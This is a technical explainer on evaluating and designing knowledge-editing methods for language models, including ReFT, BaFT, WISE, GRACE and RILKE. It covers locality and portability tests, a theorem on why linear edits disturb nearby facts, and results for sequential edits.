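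The difference also appears after many edits. When Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits to the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, using the repeated-pass fine-tuning that earlier work recommended, locality was 51.2% on ZsRE and 1.9% on CounterFact. The benchmarks also differ in the facts they edit, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference, but a ZsRE locality score clearly can't replace a test on neighbouring facts.

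The test prompt "The capital of the United States is" keeps the edited subject but changes the relation. Such prompts should be hard for methods that edit the hidden state at the subject's name, because these methods act on every prompt that contains the name. MEGA, the hidden-state editor described in the previous section, did much worse on other facts about the edited subject than on CounterFact's locality prompts, though the two tests used different datasets.

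EasyEdit also includes a distraction test, which puts the edited statement in front of an unrelated prompt: "The president of the United States is Donald Trump. The prime minister of the United Kingdom is". An edit that makes the model output "Trump" too often is more likely to fail this test.

High locality is not useful if the edit itself fails. GRACE, which looks up stored edits by comparing hidden states, scored 100% on locality in every test with a single edit, but gave an acceptable new answer to under 2% of QAEdit questions in free generation. Averaging the criteria hides this kind of failure. In Jeong and colleagues' results, the unedited Llama model has an overall ZsRE score of 53.3, about the same as one of the editing methods, because its perfect locality and intact general skills make up for the missing edits.

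### Testing the consequences

Portability tests need a list of facts that ought to change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built one in 2024 with RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, and Liu, Li and colleagues took both of their WikiData sets from it. It has six kinds of test. Adapted to the president where possible, they are:

| Test | Example | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | The office held by Donald Trump is | president of the United States |
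| A further fact about the new answer | The wife of the US president is | Melania Trump |
| Subject described indirectly | The president of the country whose capital is Washington, D.C. is | Donald Trump |
| Another name for the subject | The president of the USA is | Donald Trump |
| Other correct answers to the same question | After adding a sibling: the siblings of this person are | the earlier siblings too |
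| Other facts about the subject | The capital of the United States is | Washington, D.C. |

The last two rows test what should stay the same, so EasyEdit counts them under locality. Its portability score covers reasoning, aliases and reversed relations.

A model that never learned whom Trump married can fail the question about the president's wife even if the edit worked. RippleEdits therefore tests such linking facts first and drops a question if the model gets them wrong. Without this check, a portability score partly measures what the original model had learned.

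### Looking beyond fixed prompts

Benchmarks with a fixed list of prompts can miss damage anywhere else. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried to cover more ground without writing more questions. They took 2,000 CounterFact prompts and added random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input, changing the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. Three noisy versions of each gave 6,000 inputs. They ran these through the model before and after editing and compared the final hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction:

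$$\text{embedding stability} = \cos(h_{\text{before}}, h_{\text{after}})$$

In GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.6% of CounterFact edits, but its embedding stability, a cosine similarity, was only 0.68. ROME's was 0.54. These scores reflect changes that comparing top answers would miss, but a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 32% of facts broke. Even a good edit should score below 1, because a slightly noisy version of the edit prompt may still be about the edited fact, in which case the hidden state should change.

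Jeong and colleagues instead kept ordinary prompts and looked at the full list of next-token probabilities. If $p$ is the distribution before the edit and $q$ the one after it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

is zero if the two are identical and grows as they separate. An answer whose probability falls from 90% to 50% still counts as preserved under the usual locality score, but the divergence registers the change. On locality prompts after 3,000 CounterFact edits, it averaged 10.1 at the answer tokens for repeated-pass fine-tuning and 1.1 for KLOD, a training method designed to keep these probabilities stable.

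Longer outputs need to be tested separately. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) used a machine-rated survey and a classifier to judge longer passages written by edited models. The results had very little relationship with the usual short-answer scores, even though the survey was designed to extend the four criteria behind those scores.

### A test for the president edit

A reasonable test of one edit needs about 130 prompts:

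| Group | Number | Example | Pass if the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt, bare and with an instruction | 2 | The president of the United States is | names Donald Trump |
| Rephrasings and aliases | 20 | Who currently leads the US government? | names Donald Trump |
| Consequences | 10 | The first lady of the United States is | follows from the edit |
| Same subject, other relation | 20 | The largest city in the United States is | matches the unedited model |
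| Same relation, other subject | 20 | The president of France is | matches the unedited model |
| Random questions | 50 | When was the clock tower built in London? | matches the unedited model |
| Open-ended requests | 5 | Write a paragraph about the US government | doesn't contradict the edit |

The prompt about the largest city is a particularly good test for ReFT. It ends in "United States is", so an intervention on the last three prompt tokens acts on the same words as in the edit prompt.

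1. Run all the prompts through the unedited model, always choosing the most probable token. Stop at an end marker or after 50 tokens for short answers, and allow a few hundred for the open-ended requests. Save the replies.
2. Remove any consequence question whose linking fact the model doesn't know.
3. Attach the edit and run the prompts again with the same settings. The functions must act at the positions used in training, including generated tokens if training covered the answer.
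4. Compare the replies automatically, then read every one that differs. "Emmanuel Macron" and "currently Emmanuel Macron" are the same answer.
5. Report each group separately, with the number of prompts.

Twenty prompts are enough to find a common fault but not to rule out a rare one. If all 20 in a group pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If the group has 100 prompts and all pass, that limit falls to 3%. Both figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of the questions people will ask.

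The pattern of failures suggests where to look:

| What happens | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The edit prompt works but rephrasings get "Joe Biden" | The edit depends on the exact wording | Train on several phrasings |
| France's president becomes Donald Trump | The edit responds to the relation and ignores the subject | Add neighbouring facts that should stay the same |
| The largest US city becomes Donald Trump | The edit responds to the subject or the final tokens | Add other questions about the United States |
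| Random questions also change | The function moves almost every hidden state | Train for fewer steps or edit fewer layers |
| The reply starts with "Donald" and returns to Biden | The functions may not be acting on the generated tokens | Check the positions against those used in training |
| The reply is right but repeats or rambles | Training never covered the end of the answer | Add an end marker to the training answer |
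| The president is right but the first lady is still Jill Biden | The new answer doesn't reach related questions | Train on some consequences and test on others |

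## Why an edit can disturb unrelated facts

Poor training can explain some failed locality tests, such as when an edited model names Donald Trump as France's president. But Liu and colleagues proved that some disturbance is inherent in ReFT if two assumptions about hidden states hold. An edit that works for every small variation of the original hidden state must also move certain nearby states that belong to unrelated facts.

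ReFT's orthogonal subspace restricts only the directions in which a hidden state can move, so it does not ensure that an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged. However, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which uses ReFT in its editing experiments, describes the subspace as a way to ensure that an edit influences nothing else.

### What the theorem assumes

Let $h_0$ be the hidden state at an edited position before the edit, and let $t = \Phi(h_0)$ be the state after it. Liu and colleagues assume that the model gives the new answer when the hidden state equals $t$. They accept that this may fail in difficult cases, but the theorem only concerns successful edits. ReFT changes only hidden states, so a successful edit must have reached a state that produces the new answer.

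They also assume that each hidden state $h$ can shift slightly, by up to some distance $\varepsilon(h)$, without changing the model's answer. They call the set of points within this distance the stable ball of $h$.

The idea comes from GRACE, an editing method introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (2022). GRACE stores the hidden state of each edited prompt with a radius, and applies the edit to any later state that falls within that radius. But the radius starts at a preset value and is adjusted as new edits arrive, so it doesn't measure how stable a fact is.

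Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". In the first prompt, they replaced the last token's hidden state after layer 1 with a mixture of the two prompts' states, and gradually increased the second prompt's share. In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The jump was sharper in larger models and in models with more training. For pairs with similar meanings, the output changed gradually, which the researchers take as a sign that both states lie in the same stable region.

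These results support the idea that answers tolerate small shifts, but the regions may not be balls. Most of the tests also used layer 1, while the fact-editing recipe uses layers 9 to 28. At layer 7 of a larger Qwen2 model, the change was smoother but still had a clear jump. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma, one of the three models that Liu and colleagues edited, was an exception.

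A hidden state in a middle layer doesn't determine the answer by itself, because later layers also attend to other tokens in the prompt. The same vector could therefore lead to different answers in different prompts, whereas in the theorem, each state carries one piece of knowledge.

### The theorem

The old state $h_0$ has a ball of radius $\varepsilon_0$, the target $t$ has a ball of radius $\varepsilon_t$, and the distance between the two states is $D = \|t - h_0\|$. Liu and colleagues say an edit has good generality if it sends every state in the old ball into the target's ball.

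$$\|\Phi(h) - t\| < \varepsilon_t \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|h - h_0\| \le \varepsilon_0$$

Now take the hidden state $u$ of an unrelated fact, with a stable ball of radius $\varepsilon_u$. Suppose that this ball just touches the old state's ball, so that $\|u - h_0\| = \varepsilon_u + \varepsilon_0$, and that it is small enough:

$$\varepsilon_u < \frac{D - (\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_0)}{\varepsilon_t + 2\varepsilon_0}\,\varepsilon_0$$

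Then the edit moves $u$ out of its own stable ball.

### The proof

The proof depends on the fact that LoReFT computes its change from the hidden state with a single linear formula. It can be written as

$$\Phi(h) = (I + H)h + R^Tb, \qquad H = R^T(A - R)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

1. **The same matrix acts on every difference.** Subtracting one edited state from another cancels the constant $R^Tb$, which leaves $\Phi(h) - \Phi(h_0) = (I + H)(h - h_0)$.
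2. **Generality limits stretching.** The edit has to fit a ball of radius $\varepsilon_0$ into one of radius $\varepsilon_t$. The matrix $I + H$ therefore can't lengthen any vector by more than a factor of $s = \varepsilon_t / \varepsilon_0$.
3. **The edit needs a large shift.** The old and new answers differ, so their stable balls can't overlap. This means that $D$ is at least $\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_0$.
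4. **A nearby state has to move too.** Let $\delta$ be the distance from $h_0$ to the unrelated state $u$. After the edit, $u$ lies within $s\delta$ of $t$. Before the edit, it was at least $D - \delta$ away from $t$. The edit must therefore have moved it by at least

$$(D - \delta) - s\delta = D - (1 + s)\delta$$

5. **The shift exceeds the radius.** Setting $\delta = \varepsilon_u + \varepsilon_0$ and rearranging shows that this minimum shift is greater than $\varepsilon_u$ whenever $\varepsilon_u$ satisfies the condition in the theorem.

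Liu and colleagues reach the same bound by limiting the size of $H$ itself, which can be at most $s + 1$.

### A worked example

Suppose the old state has a radius of 1, the target has a radius of 1.5, and the distance between them is 6. The edit can then stretch differences by a factor of at most 1.5. The condition on the unrelated fact becomes

$$\varepsilon_u < \frac{6 - 2.5}{1.5 + 2} \times 1 = 1$$

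An unrelated fact with a radius of 0.5 meets this condition. Its ball touches the old one, so its state is 1.5 from the old state and at least 4.5 from the target. The edit must bring that state within 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 of the target, so it moves the state by at least 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25, more than four times the 0.5 shift that is sure to preserve the fact.

The unrelated state stays inside its ball only if the edit's shift falls from 6 to less than 0.5 over a distance of 1.5. That requires an $H$ that can lengthen vectors by a factor of about 3.7, but generality allows at most 2.5.

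### Only close and fragile neighbours

The guarantee weakens quickly as the unrelated state moves further away. The table shows this for the same edit and the same unrelated radius of 0.5.

| Distance from the old state | Minimum shift | Must it leave its ball? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | yes |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2.3 | 0.25 | no |
| 2.4 or more | none | no |

A less fragile fact can also remain undisturbed. With a radius of 1.2 and a distance of 2.2, the minimum shift is 0.5, well below the shift that would disturb the fact. These shifts are lower bounds, so an actual edit may move either state much further.

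Leaving the ball doesn't necessarily change the answer. The radius depends on the nearest point at which the answer changes, and that point may lie in just one direction. A state with a radius of 0.5 could shift by 10 in most other directions without changing the answer. The theorem also doesn't show that the unrelated prompt will produce the new answer. In the example, the unrelated state ends up within 2.25 of the target, but the target's ball has a radius of only 1.5.

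The theorem shows how a conflict can arise, but Liu and colleagues don't report these radii or distances for any real edit, so we can't use it to predict how many facts an edit will damage.

### Does an edit need to work in every direction?

The generality condition is very demanding because it covers shifts of the old state in all 4,096 directions. Real rephrasings may vary in far fewer. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) describes meaningful inputs as lying near a lower-dimensional surface, while most other points in the space correspond to no meaningful text. This is a modelling assumption, but if it is roughly right, an edit could handle every real rephrasing without meeting the theorem's condition.

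A rank-one edit on three-number hidden states shows how. Put the old state at (0, 0, 0) and an unrelated state at (1.5, 0, 0), and let

$$R = (0, 1, 0), \quad A = (-4, 0, 0), \quad b = 6$$

This edit replaces the second coordinate with 6 minus four times the first. It moves the old state to (0, 6, 0), a distance of 6 as before, but does not move the unrelated state. A rephrasing at (0, 0, 1) moves to (0, 6, 1), which is within 1.5 of the target, so it gets the new answer too.

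The theorem doesn't apply because generality fails in one direction. The state (1, 0, 0) lies on the edge of the old ball, but the edit sends it to (1, 2, 0), more than 4 away from the target. If no real rephrasing produces such a state, this failure does no harm.

However, sparing one neighbour makes a state on the opposite side move further. A state at (−1.5, 0, 0) moves to (−1.5, 12, 0), twice as far as the old state moved. With any linear edit, if two states lie at equal distances on opposite sides of $h_0$, the average of their shifts equals $t - h_0$, so at least one of them must move by $D$ or more. This holds without assumptions about stable balls or generality, though real text may not produce both states.

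Training must also find the direction that separates the unrelated prompt from the rephrasings, but finding it doesn't lower the loss on a single prompt.

### What the rank and the orthonormal rows change

The proof requires only a linear formula plus a constant. It doesn't depend on the rank or orthonormality of $R$, so the theorem also applies to DiReFT and would still apply if the rank were raised from 12 to 100.

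But a low rank does affect whether the theorem's generality condition can be met. In a rank-12 edit of a 4,096-number state, the matrix $H$ has rank at most 12, so it adds nothing in at least 4,084 independent directions, and $I + H$ leaves differences in those directions unchanged. If a state lies on the edge of the old ball in one of these directions, the edit moves it to a point as far from the target as the state was from the old ball's center. The target's ball must therefore be larger than the old one to contain that point.

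The worked example meets this requirement because 1.5 is larger than 1, but a real edit might not. The training loss rewards a high probability for the new answer at one state, not a wide margin around it. If the target's ball is smaller than the old one, a low-rank edit can't satisfy the theorem's definition of generality, so the theorem doesn't guarantee damage.

Orthonormal rows are still useful for calculating how far an edit must move nearby states. They make the size of $H$ equal to the size of $A - R$, where size means the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. An edit that moves $h_0$ by $D$ must then move any state at distance $\delta$ by at least

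$$D - \|A - R\|\,\delta$$

In the earlier example with $R = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $A = (0.1, 0, 0.3)$, the difference $A - R$ is (−0.5, −0.8, 0.3), with length 0.99. The edit moved (1, 2, 3) by 1.8, so it moves every state within a distance of 1 from that point by at least 0.81. This bound comes from the trained parameters and requires no assumption about stable balls. Only a test on real prompts can show whether a shift of 0.81 changes an answer.

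### How close unrelated prompts can be

Liu and colleagues' recipe counts token positions from the end of the prompt, so the edit applies to every prompt. Editing at the subject's name instead leaves prompts about other subjects unchanged, but prompts about other facts on the same subject can then have states at a distance of zero from the edited prompt's state. For example, the edit shifts the states of both earlier "Paris" prompts by the full distance $D$.

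Prompts that share words can also have very similar hidden states even when they ask for different facts. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) show in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* that "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can be closer to the unrelated prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to its own paraphrase, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". They compared such triplets from CounterFact in layer 2 of three models. The unrelated prompt was closer in 11% of cases for Llama 2 7B, 10% for GPT2-XL and 46% for T5-small, a much smaller model. In most models, the problem became more common again towards the middle layers.

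In these cases, any ball around the edited state that includes the paraphrase also includes the unrelated prompt. This makes the conflict between generality and locality more realistic, but it also shows a weakness in the theorem. If a stable ball contains only states with the same answer, the paraphrase must lie outside it, so the theorem's definition of generality doesn't cover that paraphrase. A linear edit might still separate the two prompts if they lie in different directions.

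The token position also matters. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. On CounterFact, the last token's hidden state separated paraphrases from unrelated prompts less reliably than an average over all tokens, and the separation improved only in later layers. An edit that acts on the final tokens in early or middle layers may therefore struggle to change the answers to paraphrases without also affecting unrelated prompts.

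The same researchers also tested whether shared wording affects real edits. They edited facts with AlphaEdit, which changes weights, and then asked for unrelated facts about other subjects, using both the wording of the edit and different wording. The model's top prediction changed on 56.6% of the prompts with shared wording and on 49.3% of the others. Shared wording therefore increased the damage, but most of the damage occurred even without it. The experiment didn't include ReFT.

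An edit is also more likely to change unrelated facts about the same subject than facts about other subjects. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, which tested four weight-editing methods on Llama 3 8B. For each of 1,000 sampled edits, they checked two unrelated facts. One had the same subject as the edit, such as the capital of the United States after an edit to its president. The other had a different subject, relation and object, such as the founder of Microsoft. Their explanation is that a model encodes many attributes in one representation of the subject, so changing one attribute can disturb the others.

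ReFT's results show a similar pattern. After a single edit to Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues measured a locality of 93% on ZsRE, but only 62% and 74% on the two WikiData sets. Most of the WikiData locality prompts are about the edited subject, whereas ZsRE prompts can be about something unrelated. In one ZsRE record reproduced in *O-Edit* (2024), the edit changes which university Watts Humphrey attended, and the locality prompt is about the cast of the film *Hacksaw Ridge*. The datasets also contain different edits, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

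### Dimensions that barely contribute

Liu and colleagues give another reason why one fixed linear function may suit fact editing poorly. They trained rank-12 edits and measured how far each of the 12 dimensions moved the hidden state. For row $r_k$ of $R$, with the corresponding row $a_k$ of $A$ and entry $b_k$ of $b$, the size of this movement is

$$|a_k^Th + b_k - r_k^Th|$$

Liu and colleagues counted a dimension as redundant if the most active dimension moved at least a chosen number of times as much. If that number is 10 and four dimensions move by 3, 2, 0.2 and 0.1, the last two are redundant. The number of redundant dimensions varied between kinds of knowledge, so they conclude that some facts are harder to edit than others and that ReFT can't adapt its subspace to the difference. To address this, they propose BaFT, the weighted variant of ReFT mentioned earlier.

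The count depends on which axes describe the subspace, so it is less informative than it seems. Suppose an edit moves a state by 3 along one row and by 4 along another. Rotating those two rows within their plane, and adjusting $A$ and $b$ to match, gives exactly the same function. But the rotation can change the movement to 5 along one row and 0 along the other, which makes a previously active dimension redundant. For any single hidden state, some choice of axes makes 11 of the 12 dimensions redundant.

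The variation between kinds of knowledge may still reflect a real difference, since the edits used the same training procedure. But we can't tell from the count which dimensions disturb unrelated facts. A dimension that hardly moves the edited state may move another state a long way, because how far it moves a state depends on $h$.

### How general ability can survive

Disturbing nearby facts doesn't necessarily make a model worse at everything else. Liu and colleagues edited 100 facts from ZsRE into Llama 2 7B, then tested the model on PIQA. *PIQA* (2019) introduced this benchmark to test common sense about the physical world. A question might ask whether to dry wet shoes with newspaper or with cling film. Each question has two options, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Liu and colleagues took the idea for the test from *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), which measured PIQA accuracy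 after 100 edits made one after another.

| Editing method | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| ReFT | 77% |
| FT-L | 75% |
| MEMIT | 52% |
| ROME | 50% |
| AdaLoRA | 48% |

ReFT left accuracy unchanged to the nearest percentage point, while MEMIT, ROME and AdaLoRA reduced it to roughly the level of guessing. This is good evidence that 100 ReFT edits don't cause a general breakdown.

A model can keep almost all of its PIQA score while changing most of its answers to unrelated factual questions, so a stable PIQA score is only weak evidence of locality. After 100 ZsRE edits to Llama 2, FT-L, which fine-tunes a single layer, lost only two points on PIQA. In a separate test with the same model and number of ZsRE edits, its locality was only 9%, compared with 83% for ReFT.

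PIQA's scoring helps explain this. The tester compares the probabilities the model gives the two options and counts the more probable one as its choice. Suppose the correct option has a log-probability of −20 and the wrong one −24. If an edit lowers these to −25 and −28, both options become much less probable, but the model still chooses correctly. ReFT's functions act on the end of the prompt whichever option follows, so part of their effect may cancel out in the comparison. A locality test on a short factual answer lacks this protection, because the original token must remain more probable than every other token in the vocabulary.

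The difference in content between the edit and the question may also limit the disturbance. An edit that changes a hidden state along 12 directions to make "Donald Trump" more probable may leave intact most of the information needed to choose between newspaper and cling film. The edit also leaves the weights and the hidden states of earlier tokens unchanged, so later layers can still use most of the original question.

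Distance alone can't explain the result, because the effect of a linear function doesn't fade as hidden states get further from the edited one. The rank-one edit that didn't disturb the neighbour at (1.5, 0, 0) would move a state at (10, 0, 0) by 34, more than five times as far as it moved the original state. If distant facts remain intact, either the function happens to produce small shifts on real prompts or those facts remain intact despite large ones.

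## Limiting an edit to the right prompts and keeping many edits apart

Liu, Li and colleagues tested sequential editing by training the same four LoReFT functions on one ZsRE fact after another and checking all the facts at the end. On Llama 2 7B, reliability dropped from 100% after one edit to 90% after ten and 58% after 1,000. Locality at the same points was 94%, 88% and 73%. The other two models lost even more reliability and ended with lower locality.

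| Model | Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 100 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 58 | 56 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 100 | 97 | 93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 48 | 45 | 64 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 1 | 100 | 86 | 91 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 1,000 | 50 | 46 | 65 |

*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that an unedited Llama 2 7B scores 36% on ZsRE. After 1,000 edits, ReFT was therefore only about 22 points better than no editing, and it had changed roughly a quarter of the tokens in unrelated answers.

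### Overwriting explains only part of the decline

All 1,000 facts share the 393,264 parameters of one set of functions, and training on the last fact does nothing to preserve the first. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same weakness when it trains on one fact at a time, and repeated passes over all the facts fixed it in that case. The closest test for ReFT is batched editing, in which Liu, Li and colleagues trained the functions on 10 or 50 facts at once, then moved on to the next batch without returning to earlier ones.

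Batches helped with moderate numbers of facts. On Llama 2, ten batches of ten gave a reliability of 92%, compared with about 76% for 100 separate edits. At 1,000 facts, most of that advantage had disappeared:

| How ReFT learned 1,000 facts | Llama 2: reliability | Llama 2: locality | Llama 3: reliability | Llama 3: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 58 | 73 | 48 | 64 |
| In batches of 10 | 64 | 76 | 46 | 44 |
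| In batches of 50 | 60 | 74 | 48 | 43 |

The batched runs also used a lower learning rate and allowed more steps per batch, so batch size isn't the only difference.

Overwriting can't explain the poor locality on Llama 3, because locality was already down to 52% after a single batch of 50 facts, when there were no earlier edits to overwrite. Reliability was 92% after that batch, so the functions had learned most of the new answers, but they were also changing answers to questions unrelated to the edits.

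### The write problem and the address problem

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes two problems that an edit must solve. The write problem is to find a change that produces the new answer, and the address problem is to decide which hidden states should receive that change. For example, an edit to a person's birthplace should apply to every rewording of the birthplace question but not to a question about the person's employer.

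LoReFT uses one linear formula both to limit an edit to the right prompts and to keep edits apart, and its usual training loss measures only whether an edit produces the new fact. To better control when each edit applies, a method can learn how strongly to apply each part of the edit, or keep a separate function for each fact and choose between them.

### BaFT: a weight for each direction

Liu, Li and colleagues designed BaFT to avoid the conflict in their theorem, which depends on the function being linear. BaFT keeps LoReFT's subspace but multiplies the change along each direction by a weight between 0 and 1:

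$$\Phi(h) = h + \sum_{k=1}^{r} w_k(h)\, r_k\,(a_k^Th + b_k - r_k^Th)$$

Here $r_k$ and $a_k$ are the $k$-th rows of $R$ and $A$. A logistic regression produces each weight $w_k(h)$ by computing a linear score from the hidden state and mapping it to a value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. If every weight is 1, BaFT is the same as LoReFT.

In the earlier rank-one example, with $R = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $A = (0.1, 0, 0.3)$ and $b = 3$, LoReFT moved the intended state (1, 2, 3) by 1.8 and the unrelated state (−2, 1, 0.5) by 3.35. Suppose a state's score is 1.5 times its first number plus 0.2 times its third.

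1. The intended state scores 2.1, which gives a weight of 0.89. It moves by 0.89 × 1.8 = 1.60.
2. The unrelated state scores −2.9, which gives a weight of 0.05. It moves by 0.05 × 3.35 = 0.17.

The weights make the edit slightly less precise. The intended state now ends up at a coordinate of 3.80 instead of the target of 4.0, so $Ah + b$ no longer gives the exact result of the edit. Training can compensate by setting the target a little further away.

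BaFT adds two terms to the usual loss. The balancing loss discourages it from using the same few directions for every edit, which would turn it into a smaller ReFT. Let $\bar{w}_k$ be the average weight of direction $k$ over all edits so far, and $\bar{w}$ the average over all directions. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bal}} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \frac{(\bar{w}_k - \bar{w})^2}{(r-1)\,\bar{w}}$$

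With two directions, average weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.64, and equal weights give zero. BaFT includes past edits in the penalty only as stored averages, so it doesn't need to train on them again.

The locality loss requires examples of unrelated facts. If $h$ is a state from the edit and $u$ a state from an unrelated prompt, it is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{loc}} = \max(0, w(u) - \alpha) + \max(0, \beta - w(h)) + \max\big(0, \gamma - (w_{\max}(h) - w_{\max}(u))\big)$$

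The first term pushes weights on unrelated prompts below $\alpha$, the second pushes weights on the edit above $\beta$, and the third pushes the largest weights in the two cases at least $\gamma$ apart. For Llama 2, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02.

These values are surprisingly low. A weight of 0.05 applies a twentieth of the computed change, so training has to make that change about twenty times larger to compensate. If the computed change is equally large on an unrelated prompt, a weight of 0.01 still moves the hidden state a fifth as far as a weight of 0.05 does on the edited prompt. The loss therefore weakens the edit on unrelated prompts without requiring training to remove it, although the learned weights may differ by more than the minimum.

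### Where BaFT's locality comes from

BaFT preserves unrelated answers much better than ReFT, but its edits are at most slightly more reliable. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2, BaFT had a reliability of 63%, a generality of 60% and a locality of 98%, compared with 58%, 56% and 73% for ReFT. On Llama 3, locality was 93% with BaFT and 64% with ReFT, while reliability was 50% with BaFT and 48% with ReFT. On Gemma, locality was 92% with BaFT and 65% with ReFT, but reliability was lower with BaFT, at 48% compared with 50%.

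It would be easy to credit the weights for this, but plain ReFT trained only on the new answers and never received examples of unrelated facts. An ablation on Llama 2 with 100 edits separates the two changes:

| Version | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 76 | 71 | 84 |
| One weight for the whole subspace | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| One weight per direction | 77 | 71 | 86 |
| One weight for the whole subspace, with locality loss | 67 | 61 | 99 |
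| BaFT: one weight per direction, with locality loss | 73 | 67 | 98 |

Adding a weight for each direction raised locality by two points. Adding the locality loss raised it by another twelve but lowered reliability and generality by four points each. The single-edit results are consistent with this. The datasets for those tests had no unrelated examples, so BaFT trained without the locality loss, and its locality was only one to five points above ReFT's.

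With the locality loss, a single weight for the whole subspace preserved unrelated answers as well as BaFT's separate weights did, but lost six more points of reliability and generality. Separate weights apparently make it easier to suppress the edit on unrelated prompts without weakening it on the prompts it should affect. The ablation doesn't test plain ReFT with its own penalty for changing unrelated answers, which would be the fairest comparison.

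WISE gives independent evidence for the importance of unrelated examples. It is also the source of BaFT's locality loss. WISE copies one feed-forward matrix from a late layer and trains only the copy, leaving the original matrix $W$ unchanged. For each prompt, it computes how far the two matrices' outputs would differ:

$$\Delta(x) = \|a(x)\,(W' - W)\|$$

Here $a(x)$ is the input to the matrix and $W'$ is the edited copy. If $\Delta$ is larger than the smallest value recorded for any edited prompt, the model uses the copy. Otherwise it uses the original, so the answer stays the same. Training pushes $\Delta$ above 20 on edits and below 5 on unrelated prompts.

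When Wang and colleagues removed this training, locality after 1,000 edits to Llama 2 fell from 100% to 72%, while reliability rose from 77% to 84% and generality from 72% to 79%. In both BaFT and WISE, training on unrelated examples greatly improved locality but made the edits modestly less effective.

ZsRE's locality questions are already an easy test, and they may be especially easy for these two methods. The edits are well-formed questions such as "Which continent is Berkner Island in?", while the locality questions are search queries from Natural Questions, such as "who gets the golden boot if its a tie". A learned weight or threshold could distinguish many of these queries from the edits by their style.

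### How WISE and GRACE compare after 1,000 edits

The next table shows results for Llama 2 after 1,000 ZsRE edits. The scores for full-size WISE and GRACE come from the WISE experiments. Liu, Li and colleagues ran the smaller WISE themselves, because training the full version on every model would have taken too much compute.

| Method | Trained parameters | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
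| ReFT | 0.4 million | 58 | 56 | 73 |
| BaFT | 0.6 million | 63 | 60 | 98 |
| WISE, one-eighth size | 5.6 million | 49 | 47 | 100 |
| WISE, full size | 45 million | 77 | 72 | 100 |
| GRACE | grows with each edit | 97 | 8 | 100 |

Full-size WISE is the best all-round method here, but it trains about 75 times as many parameters as BaFT. WISE avoids some overwriting by dividing the edits into two groups, training each on its own random 20% of the copied matrix, and then merging the results. With 3,000 edits, a version of WISE that keeps several copies and chooses between them averaged 73% over the three criteria. It would have averaged 82% if it had always chosen the right copy, so wrong choices accounted for about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

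GRACE almost never forgets an edit because it stores each one separately. Each stored hidden state, or key, has its own radius and a trained vector that replaces the layer's output. *Aging with GRACE* gives three rules for adding an edit. If the edit's hidden state is far from every key, GRACE adds a new entry. If it is near a key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius. If it is near a key with a different answer, GRACE splits the entry by shrinking that key's radius and adding a second key.

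Splitting protects old edits but greatly reduces generality. Wang and colleagues found that the radii shrink exponentially as edits accumulate, until rephrasings fall outside all of them. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) measured a ZsRE generality of 27.05% for GRACE and 27.00% for the unedited model, as one would expect if the stored edits almost never act on a rephrasing. GRACE's 8% in the table is lower than the unedited model's 36%, so either Wang and colleagues scored the two differently or GRACE sometimes damaged these answers.

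### RILKE: a separate ReFT function for each fact

A single ReFT edit works well, so one way to handle 1,000 facts is to train 1,000 separate functions and use only the relevant one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, do this with a method called RILKE. On Llama 3.1 8B, it works as follows:

1. Run the unedited model on the edit question and save the last token's hidden state after layer 15. This is the key.
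2. Train a rank-4 LoReFT function in that layer to produce the new answer.
3. During training, also run the model with random noise added to the hidden state, and penalize any difference this makes to the output.
4. When a new question arrives, compute its hidden state after layer 15 and compare it with every key by cosine similarity.
5. If the highest similarity is at least 0.9, apply the function that belongs to that key. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

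The weights are frozen and the functions act only from layer 15 onwards, so later edits never change the keys. Step 3 helps with rephrasings, whose hidden states lie close to the original but not exactly on it. The full loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[D(p \,\|\, p_\varepsilon)\big]$$

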